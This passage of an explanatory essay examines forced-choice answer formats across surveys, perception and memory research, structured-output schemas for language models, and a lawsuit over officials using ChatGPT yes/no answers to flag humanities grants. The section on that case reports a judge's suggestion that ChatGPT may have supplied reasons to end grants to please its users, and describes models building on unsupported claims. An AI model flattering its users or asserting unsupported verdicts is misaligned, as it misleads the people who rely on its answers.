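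Even researchers who only want the other answers can use the share of people who choose "don't know" to gauge how confident the remaining respondents are. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, compared 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that this share explained about half of the variation between questions in the remaining respondents' confidence. A survey that leaves out the option loses this information.

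### Questions of knowledge

When a survey tests knowledge, researchers can check whether "don't know" hides a correct answer. Some political scientists suspected that it did. They thought that cautious people say "don't know" where bolder people with the same knowledge guess, so offering the option makes the public look more ignorant than it is.

Robert Luskin and John Bullock tested the effect of discouraging "don't know" answers in a 2011 study, discussed in the blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011). Discouraging these answers produced many more correct responses on multiple-choice questions, but mostly through lucky guesses. On open questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely, the gain was real but small. In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008) asked people who had first chosen "don't know" for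 their best guess. Their guesses were no better than chance.

These results don't contradict Krosnick's, because a little effort can produce an opinion but not a missing fact. Someone who has never thought about the minimum wage can form a sincere opinion by asking themselves whether they favour government intervention, but they can't work out the current rate that way. Smith's review makes a similar point with the same example: a free-market conservative can oppose an increase on principle without knowing what the wage is.

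People are also more willing to admit that they don't know a fact than that they have no opinion. In a Gallup poll that Smith cites, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, but 25% didn't know whether the budget was balanced and another 8% wrongly thought it was. Some of those opinions may have been guesses, but others could have been sincere, since a person can want a balanced budget without knowing whether there is one.

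### What people mean by the middle option

Adding a midpoint is a common compromise between forcing a side and offering "don't know". Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, tested what people mean when they choose it. They asked each of 3,113 people in Britain about one of three unfamiliar topics: the European Commission's performance, the importance of nanotechnology or the merits of genetically modified food. The five options included a midpoint such as "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied". "Don't know" wasn't on the answer card, but interviewers accepted it. They then asked anyone who chose the midpoint whether they had no opinion or one that was "right in the middle".

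| Topic | Midpoint meant "no opinion" | Midpoint meant a neutral opinion |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 79% | 18% |
| Nanotechnology | 84% | 13% |
| Genetically modified food | 69% | 26% |

The remaining answers were unclear. A person with no opinion can truthfully choose "neither agree nor disagree", so the midpoint can hide a "don't know". Among people who said they were interested in politics or science, these hidden "don't knows" were more common than open ones, although the difference for nanotechnology was not quite statistically significant. Sturgis and colleagues suggest that such people feel they ought to have an opinion and use the midpoint to save face.

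In a second survey of 2,084 people, listing "don't know" as an option didn't change the share who chose the midpoint on a question about the European Commission. It raised the share of "don't know" answers by seven points, but the additional answers all came from people who would otherwise have taken a side. A follow-up question did separate midpoint answers that meant "don't know" from sincere ones, but it made the interview longer. All three topics were chosen because few people know much about them, so the midpoint is probably more often sincere on familiar issues.

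### Surveys that don't accept a blank

A web survey can require an answer to every question before showing the next page. This is the closest ordinary surveys come to a forced-choice schema. In 2015, Jean Philippe Décieux and colleagues tested this and found that more people abandoned the survey and those who stayed gave worse answers. In 2007, Stefan Stieger and colleagues had also found higher drop-out, and attributed poorer answers to reactance, the irritation people feel when someone restricts their freedom.

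In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, respondents abstained far more often when "don't know" was a listed answer than when they could only skip the question. Those who didn't see "don't know" knew that they could skip questions, but did so only 10 times in 19,240, while the other half abstained 2,868 times.

The experiment ended by repeating three of the questions with the two formats swapped, so people who had first been offered "don't know" no longer had that option. One respondent objected, writing to the researchers that they still knew very little about the estate tax and that their second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

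### Which lessons carry over to language models

Fictitious questions also work well for testing language models, because the researcher knows in advance that no verdict is correct. The untranscribed phone calls and the winged leopards described earlier are examples. A tester should invent new ones, though, since a model's training data may include discussions of the Public Affairs Act.

Forcing an answer distorted survey results most for the people who knew least, and sometimes reversed the difference between them and better-informed people. A forced-choice test could distort a comparison between a weak and a strong model in the same way if the weak one guesses more often. Reporting how often each model abstains when allowed to would reveal this.

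When thousands of people guess independently, their answers tend towards an even split, so forcing people to choose usually makes public opinion look more divided than it is. Forcing a single model to choose can instead make its answers look more one-sided, because its guesses may all favour the same side.

Converse's method of repeating the question doesn't work well on a model. If the software always picks the most probable token, the answer will be the same every time, whether or not the model has anything like an opinion.

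Models that answer "don't know" may also be better able to answer than people who do. Sturgis, Allum and Smith's respondents did no better than chance when they guessed, whereas the models in Ling and colleagues' experiment beat chance on the logic questions they had first answered "Unknown". This difference may be due to the type of question as well as the type of respondent. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so effort can produce the answer. Effort can also produce an opinion, but not a forgotten fact. The two results together don't show that models are generally more evasive than people.

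The reasons people and models answer badly are harder to compare. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* draws a parallel between satisficing and the way models favour options in certain positions, and recommends shuffling the options for both. Shuffling is sensible whatever the cause. But satisficing is a way of saving effort, and a model that gets each question in a fresh conversation hasn't been tired by a long interview. Embarrassment isn't needed to explain why a model avoids saying "I don't know" either, since training that gives no credit for that answer could produce the same behaviour. Shorter questionnaires and reassurance that it's fine to have no opinion address fatigue and embarrassment in people, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit with a model.

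A close match between models' answers and people's doesn't show that both reached their answers in the same way. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) had three language models predict people's survey answers from some of their other answers, and compared the models with two simple programs that relied only on how similar the questions were in meaning. The models generally did better, but in one part of the tests the simple programs matched them when only about 20% of the answers were known. A model could likewise reproduce the human pattern of "don't know" answers from the wording of the questions, without anything like a person's uncertainty.

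The biggest difference between people and models is what they can do when no answer is suitable. A person can skip the question, complain, give a false answer or abandon the survey. Under constrained decoding with a forced-choice schema, only the false answer fits the format. Skipped questions and abandoned surveys leave gaps that a researcher can count, and from the complaint about the estate tax, the researchers knew exactly which answer to disregard. A model's log has no such gaps, and a two-value field has no room for a complaint.

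## Laboratory studies of forced answers in perception and memory

Survey researchers disagree about whether to leave out a "don't know" option, but psychologists who study perception often leave it out on purpose. When an experimenter asks people whether they saw a faint flash of light, their answers depend partly on their eyesight and partly on how sure they want to be before saying yes. Forcing them to choose between two options makes their answers depend less on how sure they want to be.

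### Why perception researchers force a choice

Suppose an experimenter shows a faint flash on half the trials and nothing on the rest, and asks after each trial whether there was a flash. An observer who says yes only when nearly certain will report fewer flashes than one with the same eyesight who says yes at the slightest hint. The experimenter could mistake the first observer's caution for worse eyesight.

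Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book, separates eyesight from caution. It treats the observer's evidence on each trial as a single number. Without a flash, this number varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With a flash, it varies around d′, which measures the observer's sensitivity. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a personal threshold k, so

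P(yes, given a flash) = Φ(d′ − k)

P(yes, given no flash) = Φ(−k)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the flash always appears in one of two intervals and the observer must say which. An observer who picks the interval with the stronger evidence needs no threshold and is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). The table compares two observers, each with a d′ of 1.

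| | Bold observer (k = 0) | Cautious observer (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes when there is a flash | 84% | 16% |
| Says yes when there is none | 50% | 2% |
| Picks the right interval | 76% | 76% |

The forced choice shows that they see equally well. An observer may still favour the first interval, but the experimenter can detect this bias by putting the flash in each interval equally often.

This works because the experimenter guarantees that one of the two answers is right, knows which one, and repeats the trial many times. None of these conditions holds for the fact-checking program's question about Trafalgar Square. Even in the laboratory, a score of 76% describes a whole series of answers and doesn't show whether the observer saw any particular flash.

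### Blindsight

Forced choices can also reveal information that people don't think they have. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to show that such patients, when asked to guess, could point to lights they said they couldn't see. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues named this ability blindsight.

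*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes experiments on DB, Weiskrantz's best-known patient. When DB guessed where a light had flashed by moving his eyes there, they landed only roughly in the right place, but when he reached with a finger, his guesses matched the targets closely, especially for larger lights. He also did well above chance when choosing between an X and an O, or between horizontal and vertical lines.

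Such results don't prove that the patient's vision is unconscious, because a patient with weak but conscious vision and a strict threshold could also appear to have blindsight. The cautious observer in the table denies seeing 84% of the flashes but picks the right interval 76% of the time. With a threshold of 3, the same observer would deny seeing 98% of them and still score 76%.

Testing this explanation requires comparing d′ in the two tasks, which removes the effect of the threshold. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, did so with two macaques that had damage to the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys answered with eye movements, and the stimuli were identical in both tasks. Their sensitivity was significantly higher in the forced-choice task than in the yes/no task on the damaged side, but not on the healthy side, where the stimuli were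 faint enough to be hard to see. A strict threshold alone can't explain the difference on the damaged side, although monkeys can't describe what they experience.

Evidence from some patients favours the view that blindsight is weak conscious vision. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR, then found in a third experiment that GR's correct choices seemed to come from severely degraded conscious vision. *The nature of blindsight*, a review of the dispute, notes that some patients do better when asked to report being "aware" of a signal than when asked to report "seeing" it. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, blindsight seems to disappear when patients can rate their experience on a four-step scale that includes "weak experience". The yes/no question about awareness may have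 forced these patients to report a faint impression as "no", much as a verdict field with only two values prevents a model from answering "probably".

Whichever account of the patients' experience is right, their forced choices carried information that their yes/no reports didn't. So a choice of "X" can be good evidence that there was an X without being a report that the patient saw one.

Forced answers can serve as a similar probe of language models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) stopped models at various points in their reasoning and measured which action they would choose if they had to answer immediately. The preferred action typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, it was also possible to identify where the model's text committed to an action. The forced preference had settled before that point in 99.87% of them, by a median of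 523 tokens. The forced answers therefore gave information about what the model would eventually do before it had stated a decision.

### Free and forced report in memory

Memory researchers compare forced report, in which people must answer every question, with free report, in which they can withhold an answer. Suppose someone is asked 100 true-or-false questions, knows 40 of the answers and is right on 95% of those, but can only guess on the other 60 and is right half the time.

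| | Answers given | Correct | Wrong | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free report | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| Forced report | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68% |

Forcing yields 30 more correct answers, but each answer is less trustworthy, because a reader can't tell from the record which 60 were guesses. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, free report scores 38 − 2c and forced report scores 68 − 32c, so forced report scores higher only when c is below 1.

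Real respondents don't divide questions so neatly into known and unknown. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, proposed a model of how people decide what to report:

1. The person retrieves the best answer available.
2. The person judges how likely it is to be correct, which Koriat and Goldsmith call monitoring.
3. The person gives the answer if that probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise withholds it. The threshold depends on the payoff for correct answers and the penalty for wrong ones.

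Forced report corresponds to a threshold of zero.

To test the model, they gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions. Some students recalled the answers, and others chose from five options (recognition). All the students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence. The students then retook the same test but could skip questions. Each correct answer now earned one shekel, and each wrong one cost either one shekel or ten.

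| | Correct, out of all questions | Correct, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, forced | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Recall, free, errors cost 1 | 38.0% | 76.4% |
| Recall, free, errors cost 10 | 38.5% | 88.1% |
| Recognition, forced | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Recognition, free, errors cost 1 | 47.3% | 84.4% |
| Recognition, free, errors cost 10 | 43.6% | 91.1% |

The students became more accurate by leaving answers out, not by remembering better, since only 1.1% of their answers changed between the two rounds. The higher penalty also made them more selective. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the students' average confidence threshold for answering was 61% when an error cost one shekel and 84% when it cost ten. The formula c/(1 + c), which also applies to a model under a scoring rule, gives 50% and 91% as the thresholds that maximise expected winnings. A confidence threshold correctly described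 92% of the students' decisions to answer or skip.

The averages also imply that the withheld answers contained some knowledge. On the multiple-choice version, over a third of the answers that students later withheld had been correct in the forced round, compared with the 20% expected from guessing at random. On the recall version, about one in six had been correct. Someone who wants every lead, such as a detective with time to check them all, might therefore prefer forced answers, provided they come with the confidence ratings.

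### When the option to withhold doesn't help

Free report improves accuracy only if people can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students ordinary recall questions mixed with deceptive ones, which tend to bring a wrong answer to mind. Many people, for example, confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The students' average confidence on the deceptive questions was 32%, but only 12% of their answers to them were right.

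The option to skip raised accuracy from 27.9% to 75.0% on ordinary questions, but only from 11.8% to 21.0% on deceptive ones, even though the penalty for an error equaled the reward for a correct answer. The ordinary questions were also easier, so Koriat and Goldsmith combined some of them with very hard ones to make a set on which forced answers were 11.2% accurate. With the option to skip, accuracy on this set was 63.0%.

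Students scored nearly the same on two sets of questions when forced to answer, but their accuracy on the two sets was very different once they could withhold answers. Likewise, a developer can't tell from a model's forced accuracy how much an "unknown" value would help. If the model is as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones, adding the value will remove some verdicts without making the rest much more reliable.

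*No Special K!* (2007) used a version of signal detection theory to analyse similar decisions on questions from the SAT, a US university admissions test. In this version, the signal a person tries to detect is the correctness of their own answer. Just as reporting a flash depends on how well a person can tell a flash from no flash and how cautious they are, reporting an answer depends on how well they can tell correct answers from incorrect ones and how cautious they are.

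People can also become more accurate by being less precise. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) explain in a later overview that people choose how detailed an answer to give as well as whether to give one. A witness who isn't sure that a car was navy blue can say that it was dark. A schema that lists only exact colours rules out both "dark" and "I don't know".

### Witnesses who remember their own inventions

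Forcing an answer can also affect what a person later believes. In 1998, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed children and college students a nine-minute film clip. An interviewer then asked them about it, including about details that clearly weren't in it. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while a control group answered only when certain. After a delay, the participants had to say which details they remembered seeing in the clip and which they remembered only from the interview. Some of those forced to invent details now remembered seeing them.

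Later experiments by Zaragoza and colleagues extended this result. In one, the interviewer either told participants that their invented answers were correct or responded neutrally. A week later, participants who had been told they were correct had more false memories and were more confident in them. In another, Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza showed people a video in which a camp counsellor fell over, told them that a prank had caused the fall, and made them describe the prank. Participants showed little sign of false memories after one week, but after eight weeks some remembered the whole invented event.

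A common explanation is that people judge where a memory came from partly by how vivid and detailed it is. Inventing an answer means imagining the scene, which can give the answer the kind of detail real memories have.

Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, combined 25 results from 12 studies. Forcing people to invent answers increased false memories by 0.87 standard deviations compared with controls (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.20). The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find no effect.

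Their analysis also raises doubts about how much of the effect comes from the forcing. In some studies, one group had to answer questions such as what logo was on a suspect's shirt, when the shirt had none, while another group could say "I don't know". People who invented an answer voluntarily were more likely to repeat it later than people who had been forced to, perhaps because people volunteered answers they already found plausible. Forcing can still create more false memories in total, because everyone has to invent an answer.

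Riesthuis and colleagues also warn that the question may mislead people, because asking about a logo implies that there was one. They found no statistically clear effect in studies that compared separate groups of people, but half of the 18 results behind this finding compared forced inventions with voluntary ones rather than with a control group, which weakens it.

### Whether language models build on forced answers

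A language model's earlier answers remain in the text it reads for the rest of a conversation, though a model that starts each conversation afresh can't carry a false memory into the next one. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested how earlier answers affect later ones in 22 open-weight models. Each test used two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question, regardless of what the model would have said, and measured how this changed its answer to the second.

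In 21 of the models, switching the first answer changed the probability of "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the remaining model, one of the smallest, the average change was 71 points. A first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for 12% to 100% of the question pairs, depending on the model.

Movement in the opposite direction can be consistent, since calling chess a sport is a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But consistency can't be the whole explanation, because one model's share of pairs that moved in the same direction rose from 12% to 81% when the prompt described the model as an assistant instead of a survey respondent. The questions meant the same thing under both prompts.

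Other studies found that models tend to build on what they have already written. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time on questions that it needed several steps to solve, then explained that answer even when it was wrong. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that models were more likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two likelihoods rose from 1.28 in the smallest model to 2.85 in the largest. To allow for topics that a model lacked knowledge of, the researchers also looked only at replies containing both kinds of claim, where the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71. In these studies, however, the models chose their own first answers.

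If a model sticks to an answer after giving it, that also doesn't show that it favoured the answer beforehand. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers had a model play a game that involved a secret choice. Nothing in the model's state distinguished one possible choice from another until a choice appeared in the text. When the software drew a choice at random from the model's probabilities and the researchers added it to the text, the model's later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time.

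None of these experiments fully matches forced confabulation, so that parallel remains untested. A direct test would give a model a document, force it to answer a question that the document doesn't address, and later ask for a free-text account of what the document said. Researchers would compare its replies with those of a model that had been free to decline the first question. They could also delete the forced answer before the second question. Unlike a witness's false memory, the model's invention should then have no further effect, unless another program had stored it and supplied it again.

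### Why accuracy doesn't identify the speech act

Whether an answer is reliable is separate from whether the speaker asserts it. DB chose reliably between X and O, but his answer "X" was not a claim to have seen an X, because he denied seeing anything. A student who was free to skip the question but confidently answered "Sydney" did assert that answer, even though it was wrong.

An accuracy score counts a correct guess the same as a correct assertion, as happened when models answered logic questions without an "Unknown" option. This causes no misunderstanding in the laboratory because the experimenter knows that the respondent had to answer, which many readers of a logged "true" do not.

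People can later report a forced guess as a memory. For example, a witness might guess "a blue cap" because an interviewer insists on an answer, although nobody in the video wore a cap. Eight weeks later, when she is free to say that she doesn't know, she might state that she remembers a blue cap.

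## Forced answers in deployed systems

In a deployed system, the people who act on a selection may not know that a model made it. Suppliers of structured-output software document two ways to handle replies that don't fit a schema. One is a refusal channel, through which the API (the interface a program uses to call the model) reports outside the schema that the model refused. The other is an extra value or field inside the schema. Suppliers built the refusal channel for safety refusals, and it doesn't cover cases where the model doesn't know the answer, though a developer could easily mistake it for a general way to decline.

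### What refusal channels cover

OpenAI warns that its models may refuse a request for safety reasons, and that the refusal may not follow the developer's schema. The API therefore puts the refusal in a separate field called `refusal`. A program should read the answer only if that field contains no refusal.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents a similar feature in the company's Claude models. When Claude refuses for safety reasons, the API labels the whole reply by setting `stop_reason` to "refusal", and the refusal message doesn't have to follow the schema. The API still returns status code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only the status code will try to read the refusal as a verdict, and will probably crash because the text isn't in the expected format.

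The Trafalgar Square claim isn't dangerous, so neither channel is meant for it. The suppliers also document what happens when a reply reaches the token limit, but that doesn't help when the model lacks an answer.

| What happened | Where a program can find out |
|---|---|
| The model refused for safety reasons | OpenAI's `refusal` field or Anthropic's `stop_reason` |
| The reply reached its length limit | A label that gives the reason the reply stopped |
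| The model doesn't know the answer | Only in the schema, if the developer made room for it |
| The question rests on a mistake | Only in the schema, if the developer made room for it |

An empty `refusal` field therefore means only that the API reported no safety refusal. It isn't evidence that the model would have given a verdict if it had been free to decline.

Some two-value fields don't need a third value. Anthropic's first example extracts details from an email, including a required true-or-false field for whether the sender requested a demo. If the email doesn't mention a demo, "false" is correct, because the sender didn't request one. But true and false wouldn't be enough if the field recorded whether the sender would like a demo, because an email that doesn't mention demos doesn't settle that. A developer can check whether a field needs another value by looking for an input for which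 every listed value would be wrong.

### When the input doesn't fit the schema

OpenAI advises developers to tell the model in the prompt what to do when the input cannot produce a valid answer, such as returning empty parameters or a particular sentence. Neither option works in the fact-checking program, because the decoder allows only the enum's two values, "true" and "false", regardless of what the prompt says. The advice works for free-text fields, or for an enum that already lists the fallback value.

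dottxt's *Enum With Fallback*, a guide from a company that supplies structured-output software, puts the fallback in the schema. It warns that a closed list forces a model to choose the closest match, and that this produces wrong classifications without any sign of a problem. Its example sorts customer-support tickets, and the schema allows two kinds of reply:

- The issue type is "billing", "technical", "account" or "shipping", and the reply contains nothing else.
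- The issue type is "other", and the reply must also describe the issue in 3 to 60 characters.

For instance, a ticket about a partner company's software timing out gets the category "other" and the description "partner-api-timeout". If the same description keeps appearing, the developer can make it a category.

This design is for issues that are clear but new, and it doesn't quite let the model say "I don't know". Suppose a ticket reads only "It still doesn't work." The problem may well be technical, or it may concern the customer's account, so "other" would be a guess too. The model could write "not enough information" as the description, which fits the length limit, but a program that counts "other" tickets as new kinds of issue would miscount this one. A separate "unknown" value avoids this problem.

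Developers can't always copy such a design from one provider to another. The top level of dottxt's schema is a choice between two kinds of object. OpenAI doesn't allow that, so a developer using OpenAI's models would have to put the choice inside a field.

Anthropic's technical limits on schemas also affect how developers can let a model abstain. A request may contain at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields that allow more than one type, such as "string or null", because both make the schema harder to process. Anthropic suggests that developers who reach these limits make fields required where possible, and have the model supply the default explicitly if a field always has a reasonable one. This is sensible for a field such as document language when the documents are nearly always in English, but it would turn an optional answer into a forced one for a field with no reasonable default. Adding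 "unknown" to a field's existing list of allowed strings doesn't count towards either limit.

### A fact-checking schema with room to decline

The fact-checking program's schema could be rewritten like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "One or two sentences, including any doubt"
    },
    "verdict": {
      "type": "string",
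      "enum": ["true", "false", "unknown", "question_mistaken"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["reason", "verdict"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The reason comes first so that it can influence the verdict. OpenAI's software produces fields in the order the schema lists them. Anthropic's does the same, except that it moves optional fields to the end, so an optional reason would come after the verdict and could only justify it. Making both fields required keeps the reason first.

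The description calls for one or two sentences because Anthropic warns that asking for step-by-step reasoning in a field may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The field doesn't have to hold all the model's reasoning, since Anthropic applies the schema only to the final reply and a model that thinks before answering can do so in free text.

The underscore in "question_mistaken" guards against changes in capitalisation. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enum values, and says that the change typically affects the first letter of a word after a space. "question mistaken" might come back as "question Mistaken", which a program looking for an exact match would reject. Ignoring capitalisation when comparing values is safer than relying on the underscore.

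The prompt should define the two new values. "unknown" could mean that the claim makes sense but the available evidence doesn't settle it, and "question_mistaken" that the claim takes something false for granted. Without these definitions, the model might reasonably file the winged leopards under "false". With them, the program might receive the following replies, which are invented:

| Claim | Reason | Verdict |
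|---|---|---|
| An odd number of people stood in Trafalgar Square at noon on 3 May 1931. | No record gives an exact count. | unknown |
| Leopards with wings fly faster than birds. | Leopards don't have wings. | question_mistaken |
| It will rain in Bergen on at least ten days next November. | Very likely given past Novembers, but this is a forecast. | true |
| (empty) | The message contained no claim. | unknown |

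If the website publishes only the verdict, readers still won't see the hedge in the Bergen reply. The empty claim and the Trafalgar Square claim get the same value, although the first calls for fixing a bug and the second for leaving the claim unrated. The program could check for empty claims before sending them, which would be more reliable than asking the model to detect them.

For the claim about a neighbour's depression, the model might choose "unknown" because it has no information about the neighbour, or it might refuse through the refusal channel. The program needs to handle both and should log which one happened. The developer should also test the new schema on claims whose answers are known, since models sometimes overuse "unknown", as they did on the logic questions.

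### Permission to decline a one-word answer

Some suppliers tell their models that they needn't accept a restrictive format. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions given to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that is still available, on Anthropic's website and in its mobile apps. Under the version of 9 November 2026, when a user asks for a yes/no or one-word answer about a complex or contested issue or person, Claude "can decline the short form", give a more nuanced answer and explain why a short one wouldn't fit.

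This is a permission, and the model has to judge which questions are contested. A user who asks for a one-word verdict on a controversial politician might get a paragraph, but one who asks whether 91 is prime should still get "No".

A developer could put a similar sentence in the fact-checking program's prompt. If the format is only a request, the sentence may well help. If the decoder permits only the tokens "true" and "false", it can't. The instruction changes the probabilities that the model computes, but the decoder then discards all the probability that the instruction moved to other replies. Here is an invented example for the bare-word version of the program:

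| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting any other reply | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| p("true") | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| p("false") | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Feasible mass α | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "true" after rescaling | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The instruction made the model far more likely to write something other than "true" or "false", yet the program's output is the same. In practice, the instruction might also change the relative probabilities of "true" and "false", but that could only replace one forced verdict with another. The schema would need a value such as "unknown", or a field for the reason, to show readers that the model was likely to answer differently.

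When a developer turns on structured outputs for Claude, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format. A developer who compares Claude's replies with the feature on and off is therefore changing the prompt as well as the decoder. To separate the two effects, the developer would have to describe the format in the prompt for the unconstrained version too, and even then the wording might differ from Anthropic's.

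### ChatGPT and the US humanities grants

A lawsuit in New York has produced a detailed record of how US officials used a chatbot's yes/no answers to make decisions. In early April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy.

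The Trump administration had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body created in 2025, took charge of reviewing the grants. Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued on 7 May 2026, reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) adds several numbers. The Council was one of the organisations suing the government, so its filing is one side's account, though it cites the government's own records. The process had four steps:

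1. NEH staff rated grants awarded since January 2021 as "high", "medium" or "low" for promoting DEI or related causes. They marked grants that posed no such risk "N/A".
2. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, submitted the descriptions of the 1,162 "N/A" grants to ChatGPT.
3. Fox combined the grants that the staff had flagged with those that ChatGPT had flagged. The resulting spreadsheet had 1,057 grants marked "Yes" in a column headed "Yes/No DEI?".
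4. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh reviewed about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. They marked these for termination as well, unless they judged that a grant fitted the administration's priorities.

Fox's prompt to ChatGPT began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It asked for a factual reply in under 120 characters, with the instruction "Begin with 'Yes.' or 'No.' followed by a brief explanation." It also told the model not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

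The only information about each project was a short description from the spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh didn't consult the grant applications or the projects' websites. Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT, and the government admitted that Fox was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

One grant description was for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", summarised the industry's influence on city officials and added the tag "#DEI", without connecting the two. Other grants it marked "Yes" would have paid for an edition of ancient Roman laws and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany.

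### How often ChatGPT answered "Yes"

The combined list has 1,057 grants, which is 91% of 1,162, but it includes grants that the staff flagged and ChatGPT never assessed, so 91% isn't the rate at which ChatGPT answered "Yes".

The other figures allow a rough estimate. If the 400 or so grants that nobody had flagged were all among the 1,162 sent to ChatGPT, then ChatGPT answered "Yes" to about 760, or 65%. The staff would have flagged the other 300 or so on the combined list. Adding those 300 to the 1,162 gives about 1,460 grants. About 40 survived, which leaves about 1,420 terminations and agrees with the figure of more than 1,400.

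ChatGPT therefore probably answered "No" about a third of the time. One of those answers concerned a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss literature about war. The model had a usable alternative to "Yes" and chose it several hundred times.

Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't go on the list of grants to keep, so the 40 grants that officials kept must have come from the 400 that nobody had flagged. That means they terminated about nine in ten of the grants to which ChatGPT answered "No". ChatGPT's answer largely determined which justification officials had for ending a grant, and much less often whether they ended it. An "unclear" option might have made the spreadsheet more accurate without saving many grants.

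### How much the format explains

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears of what goes wrong when a model has to answer yes or no. One reason is that the format was only an instruction, the weakest kind of forcing. ChatGPT could have written "Unclear", and the plastics reply suggests that it didn't follow the instructions strictly. That reply is nearly 180 characters long and starts its explanation with "This description", so if Fox used the same prompt for every grant, the reply broke both the length limit and the ban on that phrase. The prompt also didn't prevent the model from expressing doubt after its "Yes" or "No", although 120 characters leave little room for it.

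The correct answer for the plastics grant was "No", because the description had nothing to do with diversity, equity or inclusion. The model could have given that answer but chose "Yes", and it might have done the same if "unclear" had been an option.

The wording of the question probably explains many of the other "Yes" answers, because "relate at all" covers even weak connections. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because its description promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, which, taken literally, does relate to inclusion. The NEH staff had answered a narrower question, whether a grant promoted DEI, so their "N/A" and ChatGPT's "Yes" can both be reasonable answers about the same museum. The problem arose when Fox put the answers to these two questions in the same column. The broad wording can't explain the plastics reply, which didn't name even a weak connection.

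A person given the same task might well have asked what counts as DEI. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox believed that any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion qualified. ChatGPT never received that definition, and the requested format left no obvious place to ask for one. The format probably mattered most here, because it encouraged the model to interpret the term itself, 1,162 times, without recording how.

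The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, which may also have contributed, because models tend to write explanations that support an answer they have already given. The plastics reply looks like an example, since it restates the description and then attaches a label. But a poor explanation after a verdict doesn't prove that the order caused the verdict.

McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied them to please its users. This could only have happened if the model had access to multiple requests at once, for instance in one long conversation. If each description was submitted separately, the model had only the wording of the prompt to go on, which doesn't mention terminating anything. The several hundred "No" answers also suggest that ChatGPT wasn't simply giving the officials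 what they wanted every time, though a weaker tendency to do so could still have raised the number of "Yes" answers.

The court record contains no second run with an "unclear" option, so nobody can say how many answers the format changed. A researcher with the spreadsheet could send the same descriptions to a model again, each in a new conversation, and change one feature of the prompt at a time:

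| Change | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Allow "Unclear" as a third answer | How many verdicts depended on having only two options |
| Define DEI | How many depended on the model's own reading of the term |
| Replace "relate at all to" with "promote" | How many depended on the low bar |
| Ask for the explanation first | How many depended on committing to a verdict early |

The original prompt should also be rerun several times to see how much the answers vary by chance. A newer model might behave differently from the one Fox used, so the results would be better evidence about the prompt than about what happened in 2025.

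### From graded judgements to a column of "Yes"

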